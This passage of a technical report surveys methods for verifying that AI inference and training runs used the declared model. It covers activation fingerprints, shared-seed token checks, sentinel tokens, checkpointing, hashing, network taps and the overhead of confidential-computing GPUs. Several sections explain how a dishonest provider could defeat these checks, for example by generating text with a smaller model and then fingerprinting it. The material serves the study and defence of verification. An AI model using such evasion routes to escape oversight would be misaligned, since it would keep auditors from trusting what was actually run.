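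How much time a check saves depends on how busy the server was. On Solberg's server, generating 1,000 tokens after a 3,000-token prompt takes about 38 seconds for a single request, while a parallel pass over all 4,000 tokens takes 1.3 seconds. When the server handles 32 requests together, each reply uses about 3.4 seconds of GPU time, and the check takes more than a third of that. This probably explains why published figures differ so much. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained with the help of untrusted GPUs, reports checks up to 100 times faster than generation. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025) write in *VeriLLM* that checking takes about 1 percent of the compute used for inference, though the first version of their paper gives no timings. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) write in *DiFR* that a parallel pass typically processes three to five times as many tokens per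 second as generation.

### Activation fingerprints

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider save a short fingerprint of the last layer's activations. Every 32 tokens, the provider picks the 128 activations of largest magnitude, because rounding differences between GPUs affect large values less than small ones. It then computes a polynomial with 128 coefficients that returns each value when given its position. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For a 13-billion-parameter model, making the fingerprint adds 0.26 milliseconds per token.

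The Verifier recomputes the activations, finds its own 128 largest and evaluates the polynomial at their positions. If a position was not among the provider's 128, the polynomial returns an essentially arbitrary number. The Verifier then compares the polynomial's values with its own activations by exponent, which sets a floating-point number's scale, and by mantissa, which holds its digits. It accepts if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the mantissas are close on average.

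At most 28 exponents differed in honest runs with two types of GPU and three attention programs, while at least 125 differed when the provider used a different model. Secretly adding instructions to the prompt changed at least 67 exponents, even when the added instruction was only to praise tacos. The method also detected a provider using 16-bit numbers instead of the promised 32-bit ones. The margin between 8-bit and 16-bit numbers was so small that Ong and colleagues think the test may distinguish them only when the provider and the verifier use the same hardware and attention program.

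They report no errors in any of these tests, but they chose the thresholds after seeing the results. Each hardware combination covered 1,200 replies, so zero false alarms is still compatible with a true rate of about one in 400.

A bigger problem is that a fingerprint shows only that the large model processed the text, not that it wrote it. A provider can write the reply with a small model, run the large model over it in one parallel pass and submit a valid fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the provider must still compute the correct forward pass. However, that pass is faster than generating the reply with the large model, for the same reason that checking is. In the example with 32 requests, it would take 1.3 seconds of the large model's time instead of 3.4.

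### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by checking the server's choice of tokens. Many servers choose a token by adding random noise to every token's logit and picking the one with the highest total. If the customer supplies the random seed, the Verifier can regenerate the noise and work out which token the server should have chosen.

Suppose three tokens have logits of 5.0, 4.6 and 2.0, and the seed gives noise of 0.31, 0.69 and 1.0. The totals are 5.31, 5.29 and 3.0, so the first token should be selected. If the provider reports the second token instead, the gap is only 0.02, which rounding could explain, but if it reports the third, the gap is 2.31. The Verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from known honest runs. The provider does no extra work and sends only the text.

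More than 98 percent of tokens match exactly between an honest provider and the Verifier. A slightly wrong configuration often matches on over 95 percent, so a single token is weak evidence. In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, the method reliably detected weights compressed to 4 bits within about 300 tokens. Detecting an 8-bit cache (the stored attention data from earlier tokens) usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. These results are for a false-alarm rate of up to 1 percent per batch of tokens.

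A simpler test measures how improbable the text's tokens are, on average, under the reference model. A cheater with a compressed model can match the expected average by adjusting the temperature (how strongly randomness affects the choice of tokens). This attack made the simpler test barely better than guessing but had little effect on the seeded test.

Differences between honest servers limit the test's sensitivity. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the test could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when the honest runs came from different GPU types. Another serving program differed from the reference about as much as an 8-bit cache did, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the honest group for that model. The Verifier therefore has to decide which differences to tolerate, and a provider using that program in good faith could fail the test.

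They also propose a fingerprint for faster detection, made by multiplying the activations by a shared random matrix to compress them to a few numbers. It detects 4-bit weights from two tokens and needs 25 to 75 percent less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. Like TOPLOC, it can't show whether the model wrote the text.

### Rerunning blocks of layers

VeriLLM divides a model among many machines, each holding one block of layers. For every token, each machine commits to the numbers it passes on, called hidden states. When the reply is finished, randomly chosen machines with the same layers rerun each block from its recorded inputs. All blocks can run at once, so the check takes less time when the model is split into more blocks.

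A verifier could skip the computation and approve the result anyway. To prevent this, each verifier commits to its own hidden state for the last token and must then reveal entries at random positions. The verifiers of the last block also check that the model would have generated the reported tokens, which is meant to catch text from a smaller model.

The published test compares values from Qwen2.5-7B on an Apple M4 and an NVIDIA RTX 5090. Exponents differed in 3.2 percent of 3,584 values when the provider ran the model honestly, and in 16.6 percent when it ran a compressed version. The limit of 5 percent easily separates the two. But the test also requires at least 80 percent of the values with matching exponents to be close, and the honest run reached only 80.7 percent. Since 3,584 is the width of this model's hidden state, the data may come from a single token, which is far too little to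 estimate a false-alarm rate.

Wang and colleagues claim that their system is secure as long as one verifier is honest. However, the system normally follows the majority, so an outvoted honest verifier has to produce a zero-knowledge proof of the error. In the worst case, security therefore depends on the computationally intensive proofs that the system is supposed to avoid.

### Random paths through a committed trace

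In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the Verifier checks far less of the computation. The provider commits to all the activations, and the Verifier picks a random output value. The Verifier recomputes that value from the committed weights and the activations in the layer below, then picks one of those activations at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, down to the input.

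For Llama-2-7B, the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, and opening one entry adds 0.007 milliseconds. Verification takes 12.4 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for zkLLM, but the proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes. The Verifier needs only a commitment to the weights, but every path reveals some of them. If each path reveals the weights of one neuron per layer, 10,000 paths would expose about 91 percent of a matrix with 4,096 outputs.

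The researchers substituted the base version of Llama-2-7B for the chat version and found differences in every block of layers, from an average of 0.013 in the first to 0.267 in the last. They also tried to forge activations by gradient descent. In about 3.5 million path tests, no forgery came closer than 0.37 to the true values.

These distances compare the cheater's activations with those of an honest run, which the Verifier doesn't have. The Verifier checks only whether each value follows from the values below it, which the distances don't directly measure. A cheater could falsify one neuron and compute everything after it correctly. Every later layer could then be far from an honest run, but only one value would fail the check.

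In a layer with 4,096 neurons, checking one random path catches this cheater with a probability of at most 1 in 4,096, a limit the paper acknowledges. A 95 percent chance of catching the cheater would require checking about 12,300 paths. At 3.4 megabytes each, the proofs would total about 42 gigabytes, three times as much data as the Verifier would need to download the model itself in 16-bit numbers.

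### Delegated matrix products

*Maverick* (unrelated to Meta's model of that name) splits the computation between a weak client and a powerful server. The server computes the matrix products, and the client does softmax, normalization and the other non-linear steps. *Maverick*'s check of the products has a proven error bound that holds however the server cheats.

The client needs to check that y = Mx for a weight matrix M without computing Mx. Freivalds' check doesn't help with a single vector, because multiplying a random vector by M takes as long as computing Mx. A random vector with only a few nonzero entries would make the check fast, but the check would probably miss an error in a single entry of y.

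Maverick therefore applies an error-correcting code, which turns even one wrong entry into many. If one wrong entry makes at least 10 percent of the encoded entries wrong, a check of 300 random positions would miss all of them with a probability of at most 0.9³⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10¹⁴, apart from a small chance that the errors cancel out. Encoding M takes a lot of computation but happens only once, and anyone can check the result because the weights are public.

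The server does almost no extra work. A laptop without a separate GPU generated 7 to 15 tokens per second with the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4, and a desktop with a 16-gigabyte GPU generated 24 to 33. The client converts the numbers back to floating point between products, so the model loses little accuracy. Perplexity changed by at most 0.04 percent for two Qwen models and 0.2 percent for Llama 4, compared with 8.3 percent for Qwen2.5-32B in Solberg's system.

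The client needs a fast connection because it receives the results of the matrix products. The tests used a 1-gigabit link, which can carry up to 3.8 megabytes per token at 33 tokens per second. The client also computes attention itself, so longer texts give it more work. The method would not keep the weights secret, because the client knows both the input x and the product Mx for a weight matrix M. About 5,000 independent pairs are enough to solve for a matrix with 5,000 columns.

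### Sentinel tokens in private inference

Pal and colleagues build on private inference, in which the provider runs the model on an encrypted prompt. The user hides a few sentinel tokens among the real ones and sets the attention mask so that neither group attends to the other. The provider can't tell which tokens are sentinels, so it has to process them all. The user then compares the sentinels' logits with those a trusted party computed in advance.

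Three sentinels add 3 percent to the computation for a 100-token prompt. The logits from repeated honest runs differed by at most 10.9 in total. A single step of fine-tuning changed the logits by at least 471, and 8-bit compression changed them by at least 3,499. The suggested limit of 15 to 20 easily separates the honest runs from these altered models, but the honest runs varied only in batch size. Using other GPUs would probably increase the difference between honest runs, as would the approximations that private inference often uses.

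A provider can also skip some tokens and hope that none is a sentinel. If it skips a tenth of them, it passes each check about 73 percent of the time. But the user moves the sentinels for every generated token, so the provider would almost certainly fail at some point in a 100-token reply.

The method adds relatively little computation only for users who already use private inference, which is itself slow. Pal and colleagues report that one version of their method is about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge system they compared it with. Newer provers need less than one-fortieth of the computation that zkLLM does, so that advantage has probably disappeared.

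| Method | What the Verifier needs | Substitutions tested | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation fingerprints (TOPLOC) | Weights | Other models, hidden instructions, lower precision | None, with thresholds set on the same data |
| Shared seed | Weights and seed | 4-bit weights, 8-bit cache, wrong seed or temperature, sampling bugs | Up to 1% per batch |
| Rerun blocks | Weights of each block | Compressed model | No rate measured |
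| Random paths | Commitment to the weights | Base model instead of chat model | No rate in the main tests |
| Delegated products | Public weights, encoded in advance | None needed for the proven bound | None expected, because the arithmetic is exact |
| Sentinel tokens | List of correct logits | Other models, compression, fine-tuning | None, with only batch size varied |

### Adaptive cheaters and repeated audits

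Apart from Maverick's proven bound, none of these results limits a cheater who knows the test and designs a substitution to pass it. Such a cheater could cheat less often. If only a tenth of the replies come from a 4-bit model, the average gap in the seeded test shrinks tenfold, and the Verifier needs roughly 100 times as many tokens, or about 30,000 instead of 300. Testing each reply separately would avoid this only if the replies are long enough.

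*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* makes the usual argument that repeated audits will eventually catch a cheater, and adds that penalties can deter a provider even when each check is weak. *INTELLECT-2* uses both ideas. Its validators can check a random sample of the work without telling providers which parts, and they reward valid work and penalize invalid work. Suppose cheating saves one cent per reply and each check has a 1 in 4,096 chance of catching it. If the Verifier checks every reply, the fine must exceed about $41 to make cheating unprofitable. If it checks one reply in a hundred, the fine must exceed about $4,100.

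Auditing works only if every audit has some chance of catching a provider that cheats. A provider that generates text with a small model and then fingerprints it with the large one passes TOPLOC every time, so more audits don't help. The provider also must be unable to tell which requests are audits. Karvonen and colleagues point out that customers can already check open models by requesting replies at temperature zero, which needs no shared seed. But a dishonest provider could run the correct model for those requests and a cheaper one for everything else.

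Repetition also increases false alarms. If each audit has a 1 percent false alarm rate, an honest provider has a 63 percent chance of failing at least one of 100 independent audits. A second audit can clear a provider that failed by chance, but not one whose GPUs consistently round differently from the Verifier's. And if a provider falsifies only one important reply, audits of other replies won't reveal it.

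## Storing, hashing and transmitting the record of a run

A training transcript that allows a full replay can be small. It needs the code, the settings, the random seeds and the training data in order. With these, anyone with enough of the right hardware could repeat a deterministic run from the first step. Everything else in a transcript lets the Verifier start partway through the run, or makes it harder for the Prover to change its account of the run later.

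### What a transcript can hold

The data volumes for Llama 3.1 405B follow from a few dimensions of the model and its training run. The model has 126 layers and passes 16,384 numbers per token from one layer to the next. A batch has 16 million tokens in sequences of 8,192, and the run has about 975,000 steps.

| Item | One step | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, update size and learning rate | 12 bytes | 12 MB |
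| Hash of the complete training state | 32 bytes | 31 MB |
| Data order, as a list of sequence numbers | 16 KB | 15 GB |
| Training tokens, at 4 bytes each | 64 MB | 62 TB |
| Weights in 16-bit numbers | 810 GB | 790 PB |
| Gradients in 32-bit numbers | 1.6 TB | 1.6 EB |
| Weights and optimizer state in 32-bit numbers | 4.9 TB | 4.7 EB |
| Activations between layers | 67 TB | 65 EB |
| Weights and gradients sent between servers | 311 TB | 300 EB |

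(A petabyte, PB, is 1,000 terabytes, and an exabyte, EB, is 1,000 petabytes.)

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the Prover keep the weights from the last 100 steps, which takes 81 TB. Meta's run had about 1.15 million steps, more than if it had used its later batch size throughout, because it used smaller batches for the first 2.87 trillion tokens. Keeping the weights from every step would take about 0.94 EB, while Meta's storage system for the run held 240 PB.

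The 16-bit weights are enough to repeat the forward and backward pass, but the Verifier needs the more precise master copy of the weights and Adam's two averages to repeat the update that follows. These three values take 4 bytes each, or 12 bytes per parameter, for a total of 4.9 TB.

Activations are far larger because they grow with the batch. At one boundary between layers, they take up 16 million tokens × 16,384 numbers × 2 bytes = 524 GB, and all 127 boundaries (counting the input and the final output) total 67 TB. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to record six tensors per layer: the input, the output, and the queries, keys, values and output of attention. In this model, keys and values are one-sixteenth as wide as the other four, so the six tensors take up 2.16 TB per layer and 272 TB per step. Recording at that rate would fill Meta's storage system in under an hour and a half.

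Recording fewer boundaries reduces storage, but not enough for pre-training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents AFTUNE, a system for auditing fine-tuning. It groups layers and steps into blocks and records activations and gradients only at the block edges, and the Verifier recomputes the values inside. For models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the records took 131 to 304 GB per 2,048 training samples. With blocks of four layers, the Llama run would still produce 35 TB of records per step.

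The rounding logs that let different GPU models produce the same results are also too large to keep at this scale, even after packing. Srivastava and colleagues fit five log entries into one byte, because five entries with three possible values each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations and a byte can hold 256 values. This cut the log for one GPT-2 step from 92 MB to 22 MB before ordinary compression.

### Hashing what nobody can keep

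The Prover can discard the activations if it first commits to them. A Merkle root takes 32 bytes, so six roots per layer take 24 KB per step and about 24 GB for the whole run. If the Verifier later asks about one activation, the Prover replays the step, recomputes the tensor and opens the entry. This works only if the replay reproduces the original computation bit for bit.

Hashing takes GPU time during training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that just reading the tensors from GPU memory alongside training added 0.2 percent overhead. A test program that also combined the values in two passes added 1.6 to 3.3 percent, because it used GPU processors that training also needed. They estimate 0.5 to 1.5 percent for an optimized version, but nobody has built one, and they say the estimate needs testing on realistic workloads.

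Their supporting calculation uses the wrong batch size, but their conclusion holds after correction. They count 35 GB to hash per step, which is right for a single sequence of 2,048 tokens. The real batch has nearly 8,000 times as many tokens, but the work is split across 16,384 GPUs, so each GPU would hash about 17 GB per step. At their assumed speed of 80 to 120 GB per second, that takes 0.14 to 0.21 seconds of a six-second step, and most of it can overlap with training.

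The assumed hashing speed matters more. AFTUNE also hashes on the GPU, splitting each tensor into chunks, hashing them in parallel and then hashing the list of results. This slowed training by 11 to 28 percent for a 14-billion-parameter model and 18 to 36 percent for an 8-billion-parameter one, mostly because training stops until each hash is finished. Dividing the size of the stored records by the added time gives only 9 to 14 GB per second, roughly a tenth of the speed that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume. The comparison is loose because the added time includes saving the data, and AFTUNE may hash more than it stores. But at 10 GB per second, hashing 17 GB would take 1.7 seconds per step and slow training by about 28 percent if training had to wait. Keeping the overhead to 1 percent therefore depends on fast hashing code that runs in the background.

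Hashing only the training state is much faster. Each GPU holds about 0.3 GB of it, which takes 3 or 4 milliseconds to hash at the assumed speed, or well under 0.1 percent of the step time. A Verifier who plans to replay single steps needs only this hash, not the activations.

### Ordinary hashes and hashes for proofs

The best hash function depends on what the Verifier will do with the record. SHA-256, the usual choice, shifts and combines 32-bit words, which ordinary processors do quickly. A proof system works with whole numbers modulo a prime, so it must split each word into bits or look up the results in tables. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that one application of SHA-256 requires about 7,500 constraints, the elementary equations that a proof has to satisfy. Poseidon, a hash function built from multiplications modulo a prime, requires about 75.

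Poseidon is faster than SHA-256 inside a proof but slower outside one. Reprogrammable chips can compute SHA-256 at hundreds of gigabytes per second, but commercial ones compute Poseidon at less than one gigabyte per second.

An auditor who will only replay steps has no reason to use Poseidon. Xia and colleagues use BLAKE3, another fast conventional hash, and Srivastava and colleagues use SHA-256. The choice is harder if the Prover must later prove statements about the hashed values. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would use Poseidon for tensors on the GPU and SHA-256 for network traffic. They argue that using SHA-256 on the GPU would save less than 1 percent of training time, but that proving each Merkle path would then take about 100 times as much computation.

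That argument is weaker than it sounds, because by their own count the paths make up less than 0.1 percent of the proof, so a hundredfold increase would add at most a tenth to the total. Poseidon is easier to justify if the proof must hash whole rows of a matrix to show that they match the record. A row of 16,384 16-bit numbers fills 512 SHA-256 blocks, which take 3.8 million constraints, while the dot product that uses the row takes only about 1.5 million.

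### How far apart to keep checkpoints

A spot check starts from the nearest earlier checkpoint. Closely spaced checkpoints fill more disks, while widely spaced ones force the Prover or the Verifier to replay more steps to reach the one in question. Let N be the number of steps in the run, g the number of steps between checkpoints, K the price of keeping one checkpoint, s the number of spot checks and r the price of replaying one step. A randomly drawn check replays (g + 1)/2 steps on average, so the total is

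N·K/g + s·r·(g + 1)/2,

which is lowest at

g = √(2·N·K/(s·r)).

Xia and colleagues also count the time to start the audit, load each checkpoint and compare the results. These add to the total but don't change the best spacing.

For the Llama run, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues price 81 TB of storage at about $50,000 a year, so a 4.9 TB checkpoint costs about $3,000 to keep for a year. One step uses 27 GPU-hours, or $67 at $2.50 per hour. With 299 spot checks, the best spacing is

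√(2 × 975,000 × 3,000/(299 × 67)) ≈ 540 steps,

or about 53 minutes of training. The Prover would keep 1,800 checkpoints, which fill 8.8 PB. Storage and replay would each cost about $5.4 million, and together they equal a sixth of the run's $65 million in GPU time.

This estimate is probably too high, because it uses the price of fast disks, and old checkpoints could go on slower storage. At a tenth of the price, the best spacing falls to 171 steps and the total to $3.4 million. The exact spacing is not critical, since doubling it from the optimum raises the total by only a quarter.

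Developers already write checkpoints to recover from crashes, and a similar formula gives the interval between them: √(2 × time to save × average time between failures). *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), which describes a model with a trillion parameters, derives this rule and reports an interval of 48 minutes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyzes a training run on 504 GPUs that failed about every 56 hours and needed 18 to 32 seconds per save. With a checkpoint every 81.5 minutes, saving and lost work together took 1.82 percent of the time, close to the theoretical minimum of 1.72 percent. Writing a checkpoint every 53 minutes for the Verifier would therefore add little to training time, but the developer would have to store files that it would otherwise delete.

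*LayerCheck* (2026) describes a checkpointing system that saved the state at every step with a slowdown of 11.7 to 20 percent, nearly all of it from writing data. The rival systems it tested were slower. The LayerCheck system adjusts what it writes to how much each layer has changed, so an auditor who needs every bit might have to accept a larger slowdown. On the Llama cluster, saving 4.9 TB every six seconds would use about 40 percent of the storage system's sustained bandwidth.

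Drawing the sample during the run, as in *SciCheck*, also saves storage. On a network with 300,000 parameters, committing one epoch at a time reduced peak storage from 2,312 MB to 140 MB. The 81 TB window works on the same principle, but it holds only 100 steps, or ten minutes of the Llama run. If the Verifier asked about a step from the previous day, the Prover would have to rebuild it from a permanent checkpoint.

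A hash doesn't guarantee that the hashed data still exists. A Prover could falsify a segment and then report a disk failure when the Verifier selects it. An agreement would have to treat a missing checkpoint as a failed check unless the Prover can regenerate it from an earlier one. With checkpoints 540 steps apart, this takes the full cluster less than an hour.

### Watching the network

All these hashes come from the Prover, who could in principle invent a consistent record of a run that never happened. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore want the traffic between servers to be hashed independently of the Prover. One option is a passive tap on the cables, owned and installed by the auditor, that copies and hashes the traffic but cannot change it. The other is a network card with its own processor, which hashes the traffic and signs a statement about the firmware it runs. Cards are easier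 to add to an existing cluster, but the auditor then has to trust their manufacturer and supply chain.

Each GPU in Meta's cluster had a 400-gigabit connection, which carries 50 GB per second in each direction. Most of the devices that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list are slower than that:

| Device | SHA-256 speed | Share of one link |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA BlueField-3 card | About 10 GB/s | 20% |
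| Marvell OCTEON 10 processor | 12–25 GB/s | 24–50% |
| NVIDIA BlueField-4 card (expected) | About 40 GB/s | 80% |
| Purpose-built tap (design target) | Over 100 GB/s | Over 200% |

The links are busy only part of the time. In Meta's main configuration, 128 GPUs together held one copy of the model, so each was responsible for about 3.2 billion parameters. In every step, each GPU had to exchange those weights as 16-bit numbers and their gradients as 32-bit numbers. That came to about 19 GB per step, or 3.2 GB per second on average. Even the slowest card could keep up with that average if it had enough memory to buffer the bursts. Otherwise it would have to delay the training or leave gaps in the record.

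The same traffic averages about 52 TB per second across the whole cluster. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give a figure of several hundred gigabytes per second for a modern cluster, which is far too low for a run of this size. Covering all 16,384 links at full speed would take about 8,000 of the purpose-built taps, each monitoring two links. No open, independently verified tap of this kind exists yet.

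Taps on these cables would also miss most of the traffic. With tensor parallelism, the eight GPUs in a server combine their partial results four times per layer, over NVIDIA's internal NVLink connections. Each exchange involves 4.3 GB for one group's share of the batch. With about eight layers per GPU, this comes to 135 GB per step, seven times the 19 GB of weights and gradients that leave the server. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that the GPU's protected mode could hash this internal traffic, but NVIDIA's current version lacks the necessary interface and is too slow.

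Matching the captured bytes to the declared computation is difficult too. NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, arranges data differently depending on its settings, and some messages contain partial sums that don't appear in the transcript. The tap must also strip out packet numbers and checksums, which change between runs. Possible solutions include a modified library with a fixed format, a small program that rewrites each message in a standard form for hashing, and a special mode that NVIDIA supports. All three need maintenance as the software changes.

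A tap can count the exchanges between servers without decoding them. Every training step produces a known number of exchanges, so a Prover who declares 500,000 steps and runs 975,000 would be easy to expose. Baker and colleagues consider it a major advantage that taps could be added to existing chips. It is harder to show from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work, and they list this as an open problem.

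### Moving the evidence to the Verifier

Sending the hashes takes little bandwidth, since the Prover produces only about 4 KB of them per second even with six roots per layer. The data for one step takes another 64 MB.

The state for a spot check is much larger, at 4.9 TB. Sending it takes about 11 hours at 1 gigabit per second and six and a half minutes at 100 gigabits per second. For 299 separate checks, the Prover would have to send 1.45 PB, which takes more than four months at the slower speed and 32 hours at the faster one. Nothing of that size has to be sent back, since the Verifier only compares the final hash.

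A fast connection may conflict with other parts of an agreement. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the bandwidth in and out of groups of, for example, 128 chips, so that each group can send the text of chatbot replies but not the gradients for a large training run. Such a limit would also block checkpoints, which are about as large as gradients. The replay cluster would then have to be inside the same secured site as the original machines, or inspectors would have to carry disks between them.

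### Logs of inference

Records of inference can be much smaller than records of training because the weights stay the same. The Prover needs the tokens of the prompt and reply, the random seed, the settings and the identity of the model. At 4 bytes per token, a service that handles a trillion tokens a day would store 4 TB of tokens a day, or about 1.5 PB a year. The activation fingerprints of Ong and colleagues would add 8 bytes per token. If the server's results depend on which requests it processes together, the Prover must also record the batches.

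The cached attention state is far too large to keep. For each token, Llama 3.1 405B stores keys and values in 126 layers, with 8 heads of 128 numbers each. At 2 bytes per number, that is 2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes, about 129,000 times the size of the token. A conversation of 8,192 tokens takes 33 KB as text and 4.2 GB as cached state. The same trillion tokens a day would produce more than 500 PB of cached state, twice the capacity of Meta's training storage. But the Verifier can recompute the cache from the tokens and the weights in one parallel pass, so there is rarely a reason to save it.

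AFTUNE's approach to inference requires even more space, because it records the activations at block boundaries for every request. Saving them at every layer of the Llama model would take 4.2 MB per token, or 1.1 MB with blocks of four layers. *Trusting What You Cannot See* reports that recomputed activations in bfloat16 differed too much from the recorded ones for a meaningful check. Running inference in 32-bit precision reduced the differences by three to four orders of magnitude, but it doubles the size of the records and would slow down the service.

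## Measured slowdown from hardware attestation

Unlike replay, attestation does not require repeating the computation. NVIDIA offers it as part of the Confidential Computing mode on its Hopper GPUs (including the H100 and H200) and newer Blackwell GPUs (including the B200 and B300).

### From start-up to a signed report

The GPU works with a CPU that has its own protected mode, such as Intel's TDX. The CPU runs the AI program in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the server's owner cannot read. In a step called measured boot, the CPU hashes the software it loads as the machine starts. It then signs a report containing these hashes and a fresh random number from the Verifier, so the Prover cannot reuse an old report. The GPU signs a similar report about its firmware and settings. The Verifier checks the signatures against the manufacturers' keys and compares the hashes with those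 of the software it expects.

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the two exchange encrypted data and commands through a shared staging area. On Blackwell, GPUs in the same server also encrypt what they send each other over NVLink. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) explains that access controls, rather than encryption, protect the GPU's own memory. Calculations on data already in that memory therefore run at nearly full speed. A large matrix product on a B300 ran at 1,570 trillion operations per second in confidential mode and 1,574 trillion in normal mode.

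### Where the time goes

Confidential mode makes copying data to the GPU much slower. Yin and Wang measured 11 gigabytes per second, compared with 55 in normal mode. Launching work on the GPU also takes longer because the processor has to encrypt each command. Asad and Grunseid (2026) found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that one launch on a B200 took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. Their test program imitated a language model generating text, with 181 launches per step. Confidential mode lengthened each step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the program bundled the whole step into a single launch, confidential mode lengthened it only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds.

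The added time per step is roughly fixed, so the percentage slowdown is smaller when each step contains more computation. For a 9-billion-parameter model serving eight requests at once, confidential mode added 2.28 milliseconds to a 4.51-millisecond step, or 50 percent. The same delay would add only 15 percent to a 15-millisecond step.

Training requires a lot of computation for each byte copied from the processor to the GPU. One token of training text for Llama 3.1 405B takes up 4 bytes, and an H100 at Meta's reported speed spends about 6 milliseconds computing on it. Copying those 4 bytes takes less than a billionth of a second, even in confidential mode. Swapping whole models in and out of GPU memory requires little computation per byte copied. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this on an H100, in which throughput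 was 45 to 70 percent higher in normal mode, so confidential mode reduced it by 31 to 41 percent.

### Inference on a single GPU

The H100 results below come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026). The B200 results come from Asad and Grunseid, and the H200 and B300 results come from Yin and Wang. All losses are relative to throughput in normal mode.

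| GPU and model | Conditions | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| H100, Mistral-7B | Fixed request rate | 15% |
| H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Fixed request rate | 17% |
| H200, Qwen3.6-27B | Default settings | 11% |
| B200, Qwen3-8B | Standard SGLang, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| B200, Qwen2.5-72B | Modified SGLang, ten combinations of text lengths | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
| B300, GPT-OSS-120B | Light, steady load | 1% |
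| B300, dense models of 27 and 31 billion parameters | Many requests at once | 13–14% |
| B300, mixture-of-experts models of 26 and 35 billion parameters | Many requests at once | 25–28% |

The H100 losses are smaller than the 17.7 and 21.1 percent in the paper because Wang and colleagues divided the loss by the confidential throughput. They also report that users waited 22 to 28 percent longer for the first token, but most of that wait was apparently queueing. The test sent ten requests per second to the Mistral server, which completed only about 1.5 per second.

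Software explains the variation better than model size does. Serving programs normally copy finished tokens back to the CPU while the GPU computes the next ones. In confidential mode, the copy blocks the program, so the GPU sits idle. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread, which almost eliminated the loss on a single B200. On a B300, Yin and Wang turned the overlap off, which raised throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. That was within about 1 percent of normal mode with the overlap also off, but 9 percent below normal mode at its best.

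Faster GPUs can make the relative performance loss worse, because they shorten the computation but not the copying. With the same software and workload, Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10 percent on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26 percent on the much faster B300. Longer inputs and larger batches reduce the loss, as *EnclaveX* (2026) also found on an H200.

NVIDIA claims a low single-digit percentage loss in performance on Blackwell, according to Asad and Grunseid, and their own tuned results agree. But Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, Yin and Wang work at Phala, and both companies appear to have a commercial interest in the technology. Most of Yin and Wang's figures also come from single runs, so differences of a few percentage points between systems mean little.

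### Inference across several GPUs

When GPUs split each layer of a model among themselves, they must combine their partial results over encrypted NVLink. Asad and Grunseid measured 11 to 18 percent less bandwidth for direct transfers between B200s, and small writes took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. Even so, a 229-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model lost about 3 percent of its throughput on eight GPUs and 1.5 percent on four.

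Those figures are for prompts of 1,024 tokens and replies of 2,048. With replies of only 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs was 14 percent, because processing the prompt involves much more communication than generating each token.

The effect of longer prompts depends on how the GPUs divide the work. When pairs of GPUs shared the attention calculation, the loss grew from 9 percent at 4,000 tokens to 14.5 percent at 32,000. With a different model, where each GPU computed attention for its own requests, the loss fell from 11 percent to 2 percent between the same two lengths.

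### Training over encrypted links

Training needs more communication than inference. Asad and Grunseid trained two models on eight B200s in one server:

| Model | Normal step | Confidential step | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| Same model, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

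They attribute the whole increase to encrypted communication, but lower bandwidth alone probably can't explain it. Encryption reduced the speed of combining results across GPUs from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, so the same exchange takes 19 percent longer. For that slowdown to add 1.85 seconds, communication would have to fill about ten of the 14 seconds in a normal step. Slower small messages presumably contribute. The loss of multicast, a fast way of sending the same data to several GPUs that confidential mode blocks, may also contribute.

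Their explanation for the 8-bit result is also doubtful. They argue that communication takes up a larger share of a shorter step, but the 8-bit step was longer than the 16-bit one even without encryption.

An 11 to 13 percent increase in training time would have added seven to nine days to Meta's 67-day Llama run and cost an extra $7 million to $8.5 million in GPU time.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported far larger slowdowns in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, averaging 8.7-fold on four GPUs and reaching 41.6-fold for GPT-2-XL. NVIDIA had not released the necessary drivers, so they wrote their own encryption programs for the GPU. Each time *n* GPUs combine their gradients in a ring, each one encrypts or decrypts data 4(*n* − 1) times. GPT-2-XL needed 142 such exchanges per step, or 1,704 encryptions and decryptions on each of four GPUs.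 Sending fewer, larger messages reduced the slowdown to threefold. Each GPU also processed only one text at a time, so it did little computation relative to the encryption. The B200 measurements are a better guide to NVIDIA's own encryption, though batching small messages is still sensible.

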